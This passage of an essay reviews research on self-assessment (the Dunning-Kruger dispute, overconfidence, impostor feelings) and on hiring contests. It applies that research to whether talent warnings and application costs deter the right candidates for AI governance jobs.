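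Suppose we sort people into quarters by test score, so that the groups' average percentile ranks are 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. Suppose also that everyone has the same weak insight into their own rank, so that the guesses of two people ten percentile points apart differ by only two points on average. If people had no general tendency to feel above average, their guesses would centre on 50. The bottom quarter's average rank is 37.5 points below that, so its members would guess 7.5 points below 50 on average, or 42.5. If that tendency adds 15 points to everyone's guess, the bottom quarter's average guess rises to 57.5.

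| Group | Actual rank | Guess from weak insight alone | Guess with 15 points added | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 47.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

The final column closely resembles the Cornell results, even though people in the bottom quarter have the same flattering bias and the same insight as everyone else. The pattern requires both weak insight and the flattering bias. With weak insight alone, the errors would be symmetrical, at +30 for the bottom quarter and −30 for the top. With perfect insight and the flattering bias, everyone would overestimate themselves by 15 points (ignoring the ceiling at the top of the scale). In their replication, Krueger and Mueller found that the lopsided pattern disappeared when they removed either effect.

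Luck on the test adds to the problem. Someone who has a bad day lands in a lower group than their ability warrants, so even an accurate view of that ability looks like overconfidence.

As Kruger and Dunning pointed out, the training experiment is harder to explain by regression to the mean, because regression doesn't explain why a lesson would change anyone's estimate. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge helps people spot their own mistakes. But students who have just learned how to solve a puzzle will see that their old answers were wrong, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much of the pattern in the original graph came from missing knowledge.

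### The dispute since 2020

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested for two patterns that the metacognitive theory predicts but regression wouldn't produce. If less able people have less insight into their ability, their self-ratings should be more scattered, and a graph of self-rating against ability should curve. They asked 929 members of the public to rate their own intelligence and complete a difficult pattern-matching test. The scatter was about the same at every level of ability, and the line was almost straight. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the effect might be real for some skills but was probably much smaller than earlier studies had reported.

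Gignac and Zajenkowski's result may depend on how they converted the ratings. Participants placed themselves in one of 25 boxes, which Gignac and Zajenkowski turned into evenly spaced IQ scores from 40 to 160. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) pointed out that somebody who chose box 20 was therefore recorded as claiming an IQ of 135, higher than 99 per cent of people. They more likely meant that they were around the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. The conversion may have exaggerated the errors of able people and so hidden a real difference. However, Hiller hadn't reanalysed the data and admitted to guessing what participants meant.

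Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cited several studies that reduce the role of luck. In one, economics students predicted their exam marks, and researchers grouped them by their earlier grades instead of by the exam itself, so that a bad day could not make a good student look both unskilled and overconfident. The effect shrank but did not disappear. In another, 36 of 95 medical students failed a resuscitation test, and only three of the 36 realised it before watching a video of themselves. Dunning added that people still misjudge themselves even if the cause is statistical. Weak students in one large group expected a B− and got a D+ or worse, which could matter once they are treating patients.

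Recent evidence on the Dunning-Kruger effect is mixed. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) found that the effect was real. It combined 18 tests that members of a British birth cohort had taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, so its results should depend much less on luck than those of a single test. But *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reported on research in which people who knew little about politics generally admitted it.

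McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, gave 537 British adults questions on biology and probability and asked how sure they were of each answer, rather than asking for a single overall estimate. People who knew less were less confident. McIntosh and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones but didn't overestimate themselves as a result. If so, unskilled people may have less insight, as Kruger and Dunning claimed, without this making them overconfident.

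Chris Dawson and David de Meza corrected for randomness in both the scores and the predictions of thousands of people and found that the most able were the most overconfident, according to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*.

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. People's guesses about their rank, their guesses about their score and their confidence in a single answer can be wrong in different ways. Unskilled people may be especially bad at judging their own ability, but any such effect looks smaller than the famous graph suggests. It is much better established that self-ratings rise only slightly with skill, and both sides accept this.

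Confidence correlates weakly but positively with performance, so confident people do slightly better on average than doubtful ones. An applicant's confidence is therefore no reason to conclude that they are bad at the work, and an adviser shouldn't treat self-doubt as a sign of hidden talent.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, separated three errors that researchers had often lumped together. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when an applicant believes their work test deserved 80 marks out of 100 and the employer gives it 65. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others, as when an applicant thinks they beat 90 per cent of the other applicants but in fact beat 60 per cent. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, such as being certain that the mark will fall between 75 and 85.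 When people give ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the answer to a factual question, the ranges often contain it less than half the time.

Someone can make one of these errors without the others. On Kruger and Dunning's logic test, students guessed on average that they had 13.3 answers right, and the true average was 12.9, so they hardly overestimated their scores. But they placed those scores at the 61st percentile on average, when the true average has to be about the 50th.

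Overprecision is easy to overlook because it concerns the width of the range people guess. The person in the earlier example has a self-rating that is higher than 90 per cent of other people's. At a correlation of 0.29, there is an 80 per cent chance that their true rank is between about the 20th and 94th percentiles. Few people who feel they are good at something would give a range that wide.

### Why people underplace themselves on hard tasks

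When people overestimate their own performance, they often underestimate how they compare with others, and vice versa. Moore and Healy gave people a series of ten-question trivia quizzes. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others.

Poor information can explain why people misjudge their own ability, even if they are neither vain nor modest. People know only a little about how well they have done and even less about how others have done, so it makes sense for them to keep their estimates close to what they expected beforehand.

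Suppose everyone expects an average score of 5 out of 10, but the quiz is very hard and everyone gets 2. A typical person notices that it went badly and lowers their estimate of their own score two-thirds of the way from 5 to 2, which gives 3. They have less information about how the others did, so they lower that estimate only a third of the way, to 4. They have overestimated their own score by one point and wrongly concluded that they are below average. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets 8, by the same reasoning they guess 7 for themselves and 6 for the others.

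How people rate their own ability depends more on how hard a task feels than on how hard it is. In Kruger and Dunning's study, students solved an average of 4.9 out of ten difficult puzzles. They thought they had solved 6.6, because the tempting wrong answers felt right, and they placed themselves above average. When people have no idea where to begin, as with Kruger and Dunning's example of translating Slovenian proverbs, they tend to rate themselves below their peers.

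Much of AI governance looks difficult and unfamiliar from outside. A newcomer who opens a paper on export controls for computer chips may not recognise half the terms. They know how lost they feel, but they can't see that most other newcomers feel just as lost. Moore and Healy's account predicts that such people will rank themselves too low compared with others, even if they also think their own draft memo is better than it is. This fits the academics Zwetsloot describes, who think they must learn more before they can apply, and the students Levin describes, who are impressed by researchers' vocabulary.

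Other parts of the work feel easy, because most people already have opinions about what governments should do, and persuading a colleague resembles an ordinary conversation. Newcomers may well rank themselves too high against others in these areas. A plausible but wrong theory makes this worse. Dunning describes asking people what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5 per cent compound interest. Those who assume the money grows by the same amount each year confidently answer £200, but the correct answer is £265. People without a theory are more aware that they don't know. Someone who is sure that officials will act once they have seen the evidence has a similarly plausible but wrong theory of politics, and may feel very well qualified for a job in Congress.

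### Impostor feelings

Some successful people believe they have fooled everyone and fear somebody will find out. *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome* (Bravata et al., 2020) reviewed 62 studies of these feelings, with 14,161 participants in all. Estimates of the share of people who have them ranged from 9 to 82 per cent.

The range is so wide mainly because researchers used different questionnaires and cut-offs. Impostor syndrome isn't a recognised psychiatric diagnosis, so there is no standard threshold. One common questionnaire, the Clance scale, asks people how far they agree with 20 statements and gives a total between 20 and 100. Suppose that scores in a group are normally distributed, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. If a researcher counts only people who score above 80, about 9 per cent of the group count as having impostor syndrome. With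 a cut-off of 62, which some studies use, the figure is about 45 per cent. With a cut-off of 40, which also includes people with moderate impostor feelings, it is about 91 per cent.

Bravata and colleagues also found that impostor feelings were particularly common among ethnic minorities, and that they were common in both men and women and from adolescence to the end of people's careers. Because rates differ between groups, an adviser can't take a percentage from a study of, say, medical students and apply it to people who want to work in AI policy.

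These questionnaires also measure how people feel without checking how well they perform, so someone can score 85 on the Clance scale and be right that they are out of their depth. The review found impostor feelings in many people with successful careers, which gives some support to the forum commenter who thought that such feelings keep able people out of AI safety. But the review gives no reason to think that these feelings are more common among able people than among everyone else.

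Impostor feelings often accompany anxiety and depression, and Bravata and colleagues linked them to burnout and lower job satisfaction. They found no published studies that tested a treatment. More reassurance about their CV may not help someone with these feelings much.

### Errors to expect among applicants

None of these researchers studied applicants for AI governance jobs, so any conclusion about that group is an inference.

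Many applicants probably compare themselves with the wrong people. A student in the top 5 per cent of their university year is only average in a pool where everyone was in the top 10 per cent. If they still compare themselves with their old classmates, they will overestimate their rank among the applicants, perhaps by a lot. Employers are especially likely to see this error because, other things being equal, people who overrate themselves are more likely to apply.

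Selection also leads some capable people to underrate themselves. The best students at Cornell underrated their rank because they assumed that others found the test as easy as they did. An applicant who writes clear briefings easily may likewise not realise that this is unusual. This, together with the unfamiliarity of the field, could lead many strong candidates to rank themselves too low. An adviser who talks to people still hesitating to apply will probably meet more of these candidates than an employer does.

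Self-ratings may also be a weaker guide to rank within such a group than in the general population. If applicants' abilities are only 60 per cent as spread out as everyone else's, a correlation of 0.29 falls to about 0.18. This is uncertain, because Freund and Kasten expected a similar drop among students and found no significant one.

So we can't say whether the average applicant places themselves too high or too low. Overprecision is a safer prediction, because it doesn't depend on which of these pressures is stronger. Someone who is certain that they belong in the top tenth, or certain that they have no chance, is probably too sure.

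Looking at other applicants' work might correct some of these errors, but in Kruger and Dunning's grammar study, seeing other students' answers helped only those who could already tell good answers from bad ones. A beginner who reads published policy papers may not get any better at judging their own, and would learn more by giving a draft to someone who has edited many of them.

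## Whether talent warnings discourage the right people

If a careers website announces that only exceptional people should apply for jobs in AI governance, some strong candidates will decide not to apply, and the field will lose them. Some weak candidates will apply anyway and probably fail. Ideally, the warning would deter all of the weak candidates and none of the strong ones.

The size of each group depends on how closely people's confidence follows their ability. Take 1,000 people who would all have applied without the warning, and call the best 100 of them strong. Suppose that the warning puts off everyone except the 200 most confident. If confidence and ability are jointly normal and correlate at 0.29, the average that Zell and Krizan found, the four groups look like this:

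| | Apply | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (100 people) | 36 | 64 |
| Weak (900 people) | 164 | 736 |

The warning raises the share of strong applicants from 10 to 18 per cent. An employer with one vacancy might be happy to have 36 strong candidates and 800 fewer applications to read. But an adviser who wants as many strong people as possible in the field has turned away 64 of them. If people judged themselves perfectly, all 100 strong people would have applied. If the correlation between self-assessed and actual talent were 0.2, which is more plausible for unfamiliar work, only 31 would have.

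*When to Apply?* (Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni, 2021) uses a simple model in which people apply if they think their chance of success is high enough to make applying worthwhile. Their estimate depends on how good they think they are and how good they think they would have to be, which the paper calls the bar. A warning changes only their belief about the bar. Someone who underrates themselves may then decide not to apply even though they are well above it, while someone who overrates themselves still applies.

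Nobody seems to have tested talent warnings on people considering AI governance. The closest evidence comes from laboratory games, ordinary job markets and schools.

### People who enter anyway

Weak candidates may ignore a warning because they don't think it applies to them. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) describes a game in which people chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. The top-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so five losers cancelled out the group's winnings. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at puzzles or trivia in others. More people entered when it depended on skill, and the entrants earned less as a group.

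The problem was worst among people who had volunteered knowing that the game would reward skill. They thought they were good at it but overlooked that the other volunteers thought so too, an error Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. A talent warning might have a similar effect. If a fellowship is advertised as being for exceptional people, most of those who apply will feel exceptional, and they may forget that they are competing with one another. Still, losing $10 in a game is very different from spending a year on applications, so we can't infer from the experiment how many people would make this mistake with a career at stake.

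People can also be too reluctant to enter a field. In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes a 2007 experiment in which Moore and colleagues varied how difficult a market looked. Too many people entered when it looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. A warning might therefore be useful for jobs that look easy from outside, such as persuading politicians, but do harm in areas such as research on chip exports, where newcomers already doubt they can do the work.

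Grieco and Hogarth doubt that overconfidence causes excess entry at all. They argue that people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, and their experiment supported this. If they are right, some weak candidates would keep applying even after learning exactly how good they were.

### Vague warnings

"Exceptional" is vague, so people may disagree about how much talent it requires. Coffman and colleagues showed 200 people, mostly Harvard undergraduates, four real job advertisements each. On average, women thought they had 45 per cent of the qualifications and men thought 50 per cent. The participants also rated, from 1 to 10, how well qualified a typical Harvard undergraduate would be. Men's average rating was 6.55 and women's 5.68. Both groups were rating the same typical student, so the women seem to have thought the jobs demanded more of any applicant.

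The closest real-world test of discouraging language took place at Uber in 2018. Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024), in *Words matter*, randomly showed 60,000 people either the usual advertisements for more than 600 corporate jobs or softer versions. According to the trial's registration, *Job Credentials In the Labor Market* (Abraham, 2018), the softer versions left out optional credentials such as "PhD preferred", cut adjectives such as "excellent" in "excellent coding skills", and reworded vague demands such as "think like your enemy".

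The softer wording raised applications by 7 per cent, with similar increases among men and women. The extra men came from all skill levels, including the top, so the original wording had been putting off some strong male candidates. Among women, the softer wording attracted less skilled applicants and lost some highly skilled ones, so the results for women were more favourable to demanding language.

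This trial is good evidence that ordinary job seekers respond to demanding language, and that such language doesn't simply deter the weakest. But the trial changed three kinds of wording at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the word "excellent". A warning that only exceptional people should apply is much harsher than "PhD preferred", so it would probably put off more people, and perhaps a different mix of them.

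### Clear thresholds

A warning may do less damage if it gives the exact standard required. In 2017 Coffman and colleagues invited 1,083 freelancers on Upwork to apply for either an intermediate job that paid $70 or an expert job that paid $150. Each job took about an hour. The freelancers all knew their score on a management or analytical skills test, because they displayed it on their profiles.

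One group read only a general description of the expertise required. A second group also read that most successful applicants for the expert job would probably have scored above a stated mark on a test. A third group read an invitation for people with that score to apply. Just under a quarter of the freelancers had scored that high.

With the general description, 6 per cent of qualified women and 22 per cent of qualified men applied for the expert job, according to the World Economic Forum's *Women are less likely to apply for jobs they want*. The explicit invitation raised the women's rate to 29 per cent and hardly changed the men's. It also reduced applications from unqualified people by about 7 percentage points. The statement about successful applicants seemed to have smaller effects in the same direction, though chance could explain them.

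This is very close to the result supporters of talent warnings want, but the sample was small. About 100 of the women were qualified, or roughly 33 in each group, so 6 per cent was about two women and 29 per cent about ten. The researchers registered a larger repeat as *Whether to Apply* (2021), with 2,243 people and at least 142 in each group. The final paper, also called *Whether to Apply*, reports that making the bar clearer led more qualified women to apply, both in a controlled setting and in the field. The effects on men were mixed.

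It is less clear whether strong female candidates are generally the ones who hold back. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (2022) describes as unsubstantiated the popular claim that men apply when they meet 60 per cent of the qualifications and women only when they meet them all. In an online trial with 10,468 people, the team found a gender gap in willingness to apply only among the less qualified, whereas on Upwork the gap was among the qualified.

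Knowing the bar is also much less useful to people who don't know their own score. In another experiment by Coffman and colleagues, 1,502 online workers spent five minutes on a test of science, mathematics and mechanical reasoning. Before taking a harder test, they chose between an extra $2 and applying for a promotion. The promotion doubled their pay for each correct answer and added a bonus of up to $6, but anyone who applied gave up the $2. Someone who expected eight correct answers and a $3 bonus would gain $4.60 from a promotion, so applying made sense if they thought their chance of getting it was above 43 per cent.

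Half the workers learned that most employers wanted a score above ten on the first test. This made qualified women more optimistic about their chances and unqualified workers less so, but it had no significant effect on who applied. One possible reason is that workers disliked letting strangers' decisions determine their pay. Another is that many of them misjudged their scores. 706 workers had scored below ten, but 920 thought they had. So at least 214 workers, over a quarter of those who scored ten or more, wrongly thought they had scored below ten.

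Candidates for AI governance jobs are more like these workers than like the freelancers. Candidates know whether they have the right citizenship or three years' experience in government, and employers should state such requirements plainly. But they have no test score for their political judgement. The best an employer can do may be to describe its most recent hires, for example by saying how many had published a policy analysis before they applied.

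### Published odds

The best evidence suggests that publishing a large number of applicants doesn't put people off. Gee's *The More you Know* describes an experiment in which two million job seekers viewed 100,000 postings on a large website, and only some of them saw how many people had already started an application. Seeing this number made job seekers 2 to 5 per cent more likely to start or finish an application. It also increased the number of women who applied.

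Seeing the number of applicants may have encouraged people to apply because a popular job looks worth having. Coffman and colleagues suggest that the number made the situation less ambiguous, which mattered more to women. Either way, people can't work out their odds from the number of applicants without also knowing how many will get the job. The result may not carry over to fellowships as competitive as GovAI's, and the increase in applications doesn't show whether the extra applicants were strong.

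Publishing even complete odds is unlikely to make the right people withdraw. In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, players knew how many places there were, and too many still entered. Odds describe the average applicant, and people who think they are better than average will expect to beat them. Publishing the odds is still worthwhile, because applicants can use them to decide how much savings they need and when to look elsewhere.

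### Feedback on a person's own performance

Individual feedback can correct people's beliefs about their own ability. Teenagers in Mexico City rank the public high schools they want to attend before they take the admission exam. A booklet tells them the lowest score each school accepted in each of the past three years, so they have a good idea of the score they need. But in *Perceived Ability and School Choices*, Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana found that more than 80 per cent of the teenagers they studied overestimated their own performance.

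In 2014 the researchers gave a realistic three-hour mock exam to students at 90 middle schools in poor neighbourhoods. Students at 44 randomly selected schools then privately received a chart showing their own score, their class average and the average for the previous year's applicants. The final sample contained 2,493 students.

Bobba and Frisancho's *Self-Perceptions about Academic Achievement* found that the feedback halved the average gap between the score students expected and the one they got. Students relied less on their earlier beliefs and moved substantially towards the new information. The feedback also made stronger students more likely to get places in academic schools and less likely to go to technical or vocational ones. It raised the share of underachieving students who graduated on time by 5.4 percentage points, or about 13 per cent, although this estimate is imprecise.

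This is better evidence of sorting than any of the results on vague warnings, but the feedback was unusually accurate. Students' mock exam scores had a correlation of 0.82 with their real exam scores, but only 0.48 with their school grades. Nobody can assess a beginner's talent for AI governance nearly that accurately. A mentor who reads one policy memo and says "this isn't for you" may be wrong, and the writer will probably take the comment more seriously than a general warning on a website.

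The benefits might also change if everyone received feedback. Bobba and colleagues modelled what would happen if all of the city's applicants got it, and estimated that the share assigned to their first choice would rise from 17 to 25 per cent. But some richer students would stop applying to elite schools, and the high-scoring poorer students who took their places would be 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to finish on time. Similarly, if advisers encouraged more people to apply for a fixed number of governance fellowships, some would succeed at the expense of others. The comparison is imperfect, because funders can pay for more fellowships if enough good people apply.

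### Rejection emails

For many applicants, the only feedback is a rejection, which is often very weak evidence about their talent. Suppose a fellowship has one place for every 220 applications, roughly as GovAI did in 2025, and a tenth of the applicants are strong. If strong applicants have a 4 per cent chance of getting in and the others have almost none, a rejection should lower an applicant's estimated chance of being strong from 10 per cent to about 9.6 per cent. A rejection after the final interview is worse news, but either will discourage many people.

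The commenter on Bergal's post who thought that impostor feelings keep able people out of AI safety also accepted that the work doesn't suit everyone, and described writing about talent as a balancing act. In the past, Kairos therefore worded its decision emails to nudge applicants whose comparative advantage might lie elsewhere towards other options, while encouraging those who might read too much into a rejection.

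This is one practitioner's experience, reported without figures on how applicants responded, and it concerns AI safety in general rather than governance specifically. But Kairos, like an adviser on a call, can give different people different advice. It could test the emails by randomly sending similar applicants one of two versions and checking a year later what they had applied for since.

Kairos will still misjudge some people, and a strong applicant it nudges elsewhere may never try again. The emails also can't help people who didn't apply because they felt like impostors.

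## What unsuccessful applications cost, and who pays

Employers see little of the work that goes into a hiring round, because the people they turn down do most of it. The two people who interviewed professionals trying to enter AI safety in 2026 roughly estimated that if 500 people each spend 4 hours applying for a post, those who don't get the job account for 1,996 of the 2,000 hours spent.

Many applications now take much less than 4 hours because AI systems write them, so the interviewers also made an estimate that assumed 90 per cent of applicants made almost no effort. The other 50 would still spend 200 hours between them, or five full working weeks, on one vacancy. Neither this estimate nor the earlier one includes later interviews and work tests, and five interviewees said that applications often take far longer than employers suggest. Grant applicants have the same complaint. A UK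 researcher quoted in *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort* said, "The whole thing takes longer than you anticipate".

The 90 per cent is a guess, and a lot depends on it. Piper (2025), in *AI broke job hunting. I think I have a fix*, cites an estimate by the recruiting company Greenhouse that applications per post tripled between 2021 and 2024. If low-effort applications account for the whole increase, a post that attracts 500 people today has about as many serious candidates as one that attracted about 170 in 2021.

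If each of GovAI's 18,000 applications in 2025 took 4 hours, applicants spent about twice as much time in total on applying as that year's fellows spent on their fellowships. If nine in ten applications took almost no time and the rest took 4 hours, applicants spent about a fifth as much time as the fellows did.

### What applicants report

The best-known account of a failed job search is *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), by a pseudonymous author who applied for 20 positions in effective altruism and got no offers. The author had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. One of the positions was project manager at GovAI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute.

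The hours the author listed for each application add up to nearly 300, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The four longest applications account for more than half of that. The author guessed that searching for vacancies and looking into visas would roughly double the total. Employers paid for some of the time in 4 of the 20 cases.

A more successful applicant replied with their own records for 2018. They had spent at least 220 hours on changing careers, about 101 of them on specific applications. They had also spent between $1,000 and $5,000, or 10 to 50 per cent of their available savings, on a trip to San Francisco for advice. They won a place on the institute's Research Scholars Programme after 30 hours' work, while the original poster had spent 50 hours on an unsuccessful application to the same programme.

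More recent accounts describe longer searches. In a 2025 forum post, one repeatedly rejected applicant described people who end up unemployed with niche skills they can't use elsewhere, and who gradually lose touch with the community. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of treating paid web design work "like a side project". As a volunteer, Marais redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website. By June, Marais had promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

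Most of the 18 experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 had also put in hundreds of hours. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Seven had reached a point where they felt they couldn't keep going.

People who find a job on their second application have little reason to write about it, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how much time a typical search takes. The accounts do show that a search can take far more than 4 hours per application. Much of the time goes on courses, networking and unpaid work that the applications didn't require.

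### Why applicants work so hard for such poor odds

An applicant can improve their chances by working harder, but doing so lowers everyone else's. Economists call this a contest and usually start from a model by Gordon Tullock.

Suppose *n* identical applicants compete for one post, which is worth *V* more to each of them than their next-best option. One applicant spends *x* on applying, counting time as money, and the others spend *Y* in total. In Tullock's model, the applicant's chance of winning is their share of the total effort, *x*/(*x* + *Y*), so their expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. They should keep working until another pound's worth of effort adds only a pound to the expected prize, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Identical applicants all spend the same amount, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x* and each spends *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

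If 500 people apply for a post worth £50,000 more than their alternative, each spends £99.80, or about 4 hours at £25 an hour. Together they spend £49,900, which is £100 less than the successful applicant gains from the post, so the average applicant comes out 20p ahead.

The match with the interviewers' 4 hours comes from the choice of £50,000 and £25, so it is not evidence for the model. The total in the model hardly depends on the number of applicants. If a warning about talent persuaded 250 of the 500 to withdraw, the rest would spend about £199 each, and the total would still be almost £50,000. An adviser who discouraged people from applying would therefore prevent almost no wasted effort.

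This is only true if applicants can put in as much effort as they like. If a form takes everyone 4 hours, halving the number of applicants halves the total hours. Real applications are somewhere in between, since a form has a minimum length but applicants can keep rewriting their cover letters.

The model also assumes that applicants know how many rivals they have, don't mind risk, gain nothing from the effort itself and find every hour equally burdensome. Changing these assumptions can change the total a lot. If the chance of winning depends on the square root of effort, because employers only partly notice extra work, everyone puts in half as much effort. If each extra hour is more burdensome than the last, the share of the prize that applicants use up depends on its size. In *Success functions in large contests* (2024), where the burden rises with the square of effort, applicants use up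 only a small share of a small prize but can use up more than the whole value of a large one.

People also tend to spend more than the model predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) found a median excess of 72 per cent across the laboratory experiments it reviewed. People may overspend because they enjoy winning for its own sake and misjudge probabilities. An excess of that size would raise the 4 hours to nearly 7, and the total cost to about £86,000.

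Overconfidence can have a similar effect. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) studies people who overestimate how much their effort affects the result. Overconfidence makes both contestants try less hard when there are only two, but it can make people try harder when there are more. A later version (2025) shows that when everyone is equally overconfident, effort falls only if they overrate their own effort by a factor of more than *n* − 1, which is 499 for 500 applicants. If each of the 500 thinks their effort counts for twice as much as it does, they spend about £199 each, or nearly £100,000 in total, for a post worth £50,000.

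### The same problem in research grants

Science funders have much better data on failed applications than AI governance employers do. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's main medical funding scheme. The scheme received 3,727 proposals that year and funded about a fifth of them. The average proposal took 34 working days, so researchers spent an estimated 550 working years applying. Their salaries for that time came to AU$66 million, about 14 per cent of the scheme's budget.

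Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to get funding. Researchers also couldn't tell which of their own proposals would succeed. In 174 pairs where one of a researcher's proposals won and another lost, the researcher's favourite won 82 times, slightly fewer than the 87 expected by chance.

*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found much the same among American astronomers and psychologists. Lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal, and the time spent had no relation to success, though people who wrote more proposals won more money. This gives an applicant some reason to doubt that a tenth hour on a cover letter will help, but it doesn't prove that effort is useless, because good researchers may simply write faster.

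Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, explain why funders can't easily escape this. In their model, researchers' ideas differ in value, and better ideas are easier to write strong proposals about. The funder sees only the proposals. When many researchers compete for a single grant and reviewers judge perfectly, the researchers together give up science worth as much as the science the grant funds. Mistakes by reviewers reduce this loss, because the best researchers then gain less from polishing their proposals. Prestige increases it, because researchers work harder to win without changing who wins. Gross and Bergstrom chose illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to data.

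A job application is closer to the case with prestige, because the winner gets the salary and status. But it usually takes less work away from the field. A scientist who writes a proposal is usually giving up research time, whereas someone who applies to a think tank may be giving up evenings or paid work in another field. The applicant loses just as much, but AI governance loses little, so employers and funders in the field have less reason to notice.

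### What a larger pool buys

This effort benefits employers, who can expect to hire someone better when they have more applicants to choose from. If ability is normally distributed, we can calculate how much better, in standard deviations above the average applicant. The last column assumes a selection validity of 0.4, about that of a structured interview.

| Applicants | Best applicant | Person hired at a validity of 0.4 |
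|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 applicants raises the expected quality of the best applicant by about 0.2 standard deviations, but an employer using ordinary selection methods can expect to hire someone only about 0.08 standard deviations better.

Whether a larger pool is worth the applicants' time depends on the job. Suppose an average applicant would produce work worth £100,000 a year, with a standard deviation of £50,000, and the person hired stays for three years. Hiring someone 0.08 standard deviations better is then worth about £12,000 in total. If the additional 500 applicants each spend 4 hours applying, and their time is worth £25 an hour, the larger pool costs them £50,000, which is more than it gains.

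If 90 per cent of applications cost little to make and have no hope of success, the number of serious applicants grows from 50 to 100. That increase is worth about £15,500 over three years, while the 50 extra serious applicants spend only £5,000 in total. The larger pool is then worthwhile, although the employer still has to find the serious applicants among the rest.

Extra applicants can also be worth what they spend if output is heavy-tailed. Suppose output is log-normal, as in one version of 80,000 Hours' spreadsheet model, and the average is still £100,000. Going from 500 to 1,000 serious applicants then adds about £27,000 a year, or £80,000 over three years, more than the £50,000 the extra applicants spend. This assumes that the second 500 applicants are as good as the first. If the keenest and best qualified apply anyway, further encouragement adds less.

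Even when the gain from extra applicants exceeds the loss, the employer and the public benefit from the better work while the extra applicants bear the loss.

### When applying teaches something

Failed applications aren't always a complete waste. The commenter with records for 2018 did not count 175 hours of studying machine learning, some of it for an application to OpenAI, because the knowledge was useful anyway. The commenter also spent 44 hours on an application to the research group AI Impacts, mostly on a work sample far longer than requested, and thought 1 to 5 hours would have been enough if a sample had been ready to send.

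Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, asked UK grant applicants what they gained besides money. Of those who replied, 85 per cent reported at least some benefit in developing collaborations, and 80 per cent in sharpening their thinking. But fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied, and job applicants don't normally find collaborators by applying. Von Hippel and von Hippel found only modest benefits, and people who spent longer on their proposals didn't report larger benefits.

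Learning from the application work may not reduce the waste. Suppose applicants recover a third of the value of each hour as learning. In both contest models, they then work longer because each hour is a smaller net loss. In the example with 500 applicants, they spend 6 hours each instead of 4, recover the value of 2 and still lose 4. The learning does reduce the loss if the employer fixes the length of the task.

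An applicant learns most from work they can show to someone else. A two-page policy memo can become a writing sample for the next job, unlike a confidential test with no feedback. Answers about why an applicant admires a particular think tank are also hard to reuse.

### What employers could change

The easiest remedy is for employers to publish the odds. *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (2022) gives the Centre for Effective Altruism's recruitment data for 12 vacancies. According to the 2019 account, knowing how competitive the jobs were would have led its author to choose positions more carefully and look at alternatives earlier. Published odds may save time even if everybody still applies. In Tullock's model, someone with 499 rivals for the £50,000 post will spend 4 hours on the application if they know that number, but 39 hours if they believe they have only 49. Employers could also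 publish how long applicants typically spent at each stage, which would correct estimates that are too low.

Another remedy is a shorter first stage. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), written by an applicant, suggests asking applicants for more time only as their odds improve. If 500 people spend half an hour each and the best 50 then spend 4 hours each, the total is 450 hours, compared with 2,000 if all 500 spent 4 hours. The employer will lose some good people by judging them on half an hour's work.

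Experience with grants suggests that shorter forms alone may not achieve this. Australia's medical funder cut its applications from about 100 pages to 50 in 2014. *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time* (Barnett, Graves and colleagues, 2015) found that the average time per application then rose from 34 days to 38. Three-quarters of the researchers preferred the new system, and some said they spent more of their time on the science. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation tried a two-stage process and later dropped it. According to Gross and Bergstrom, it hardly reduced the total workload.

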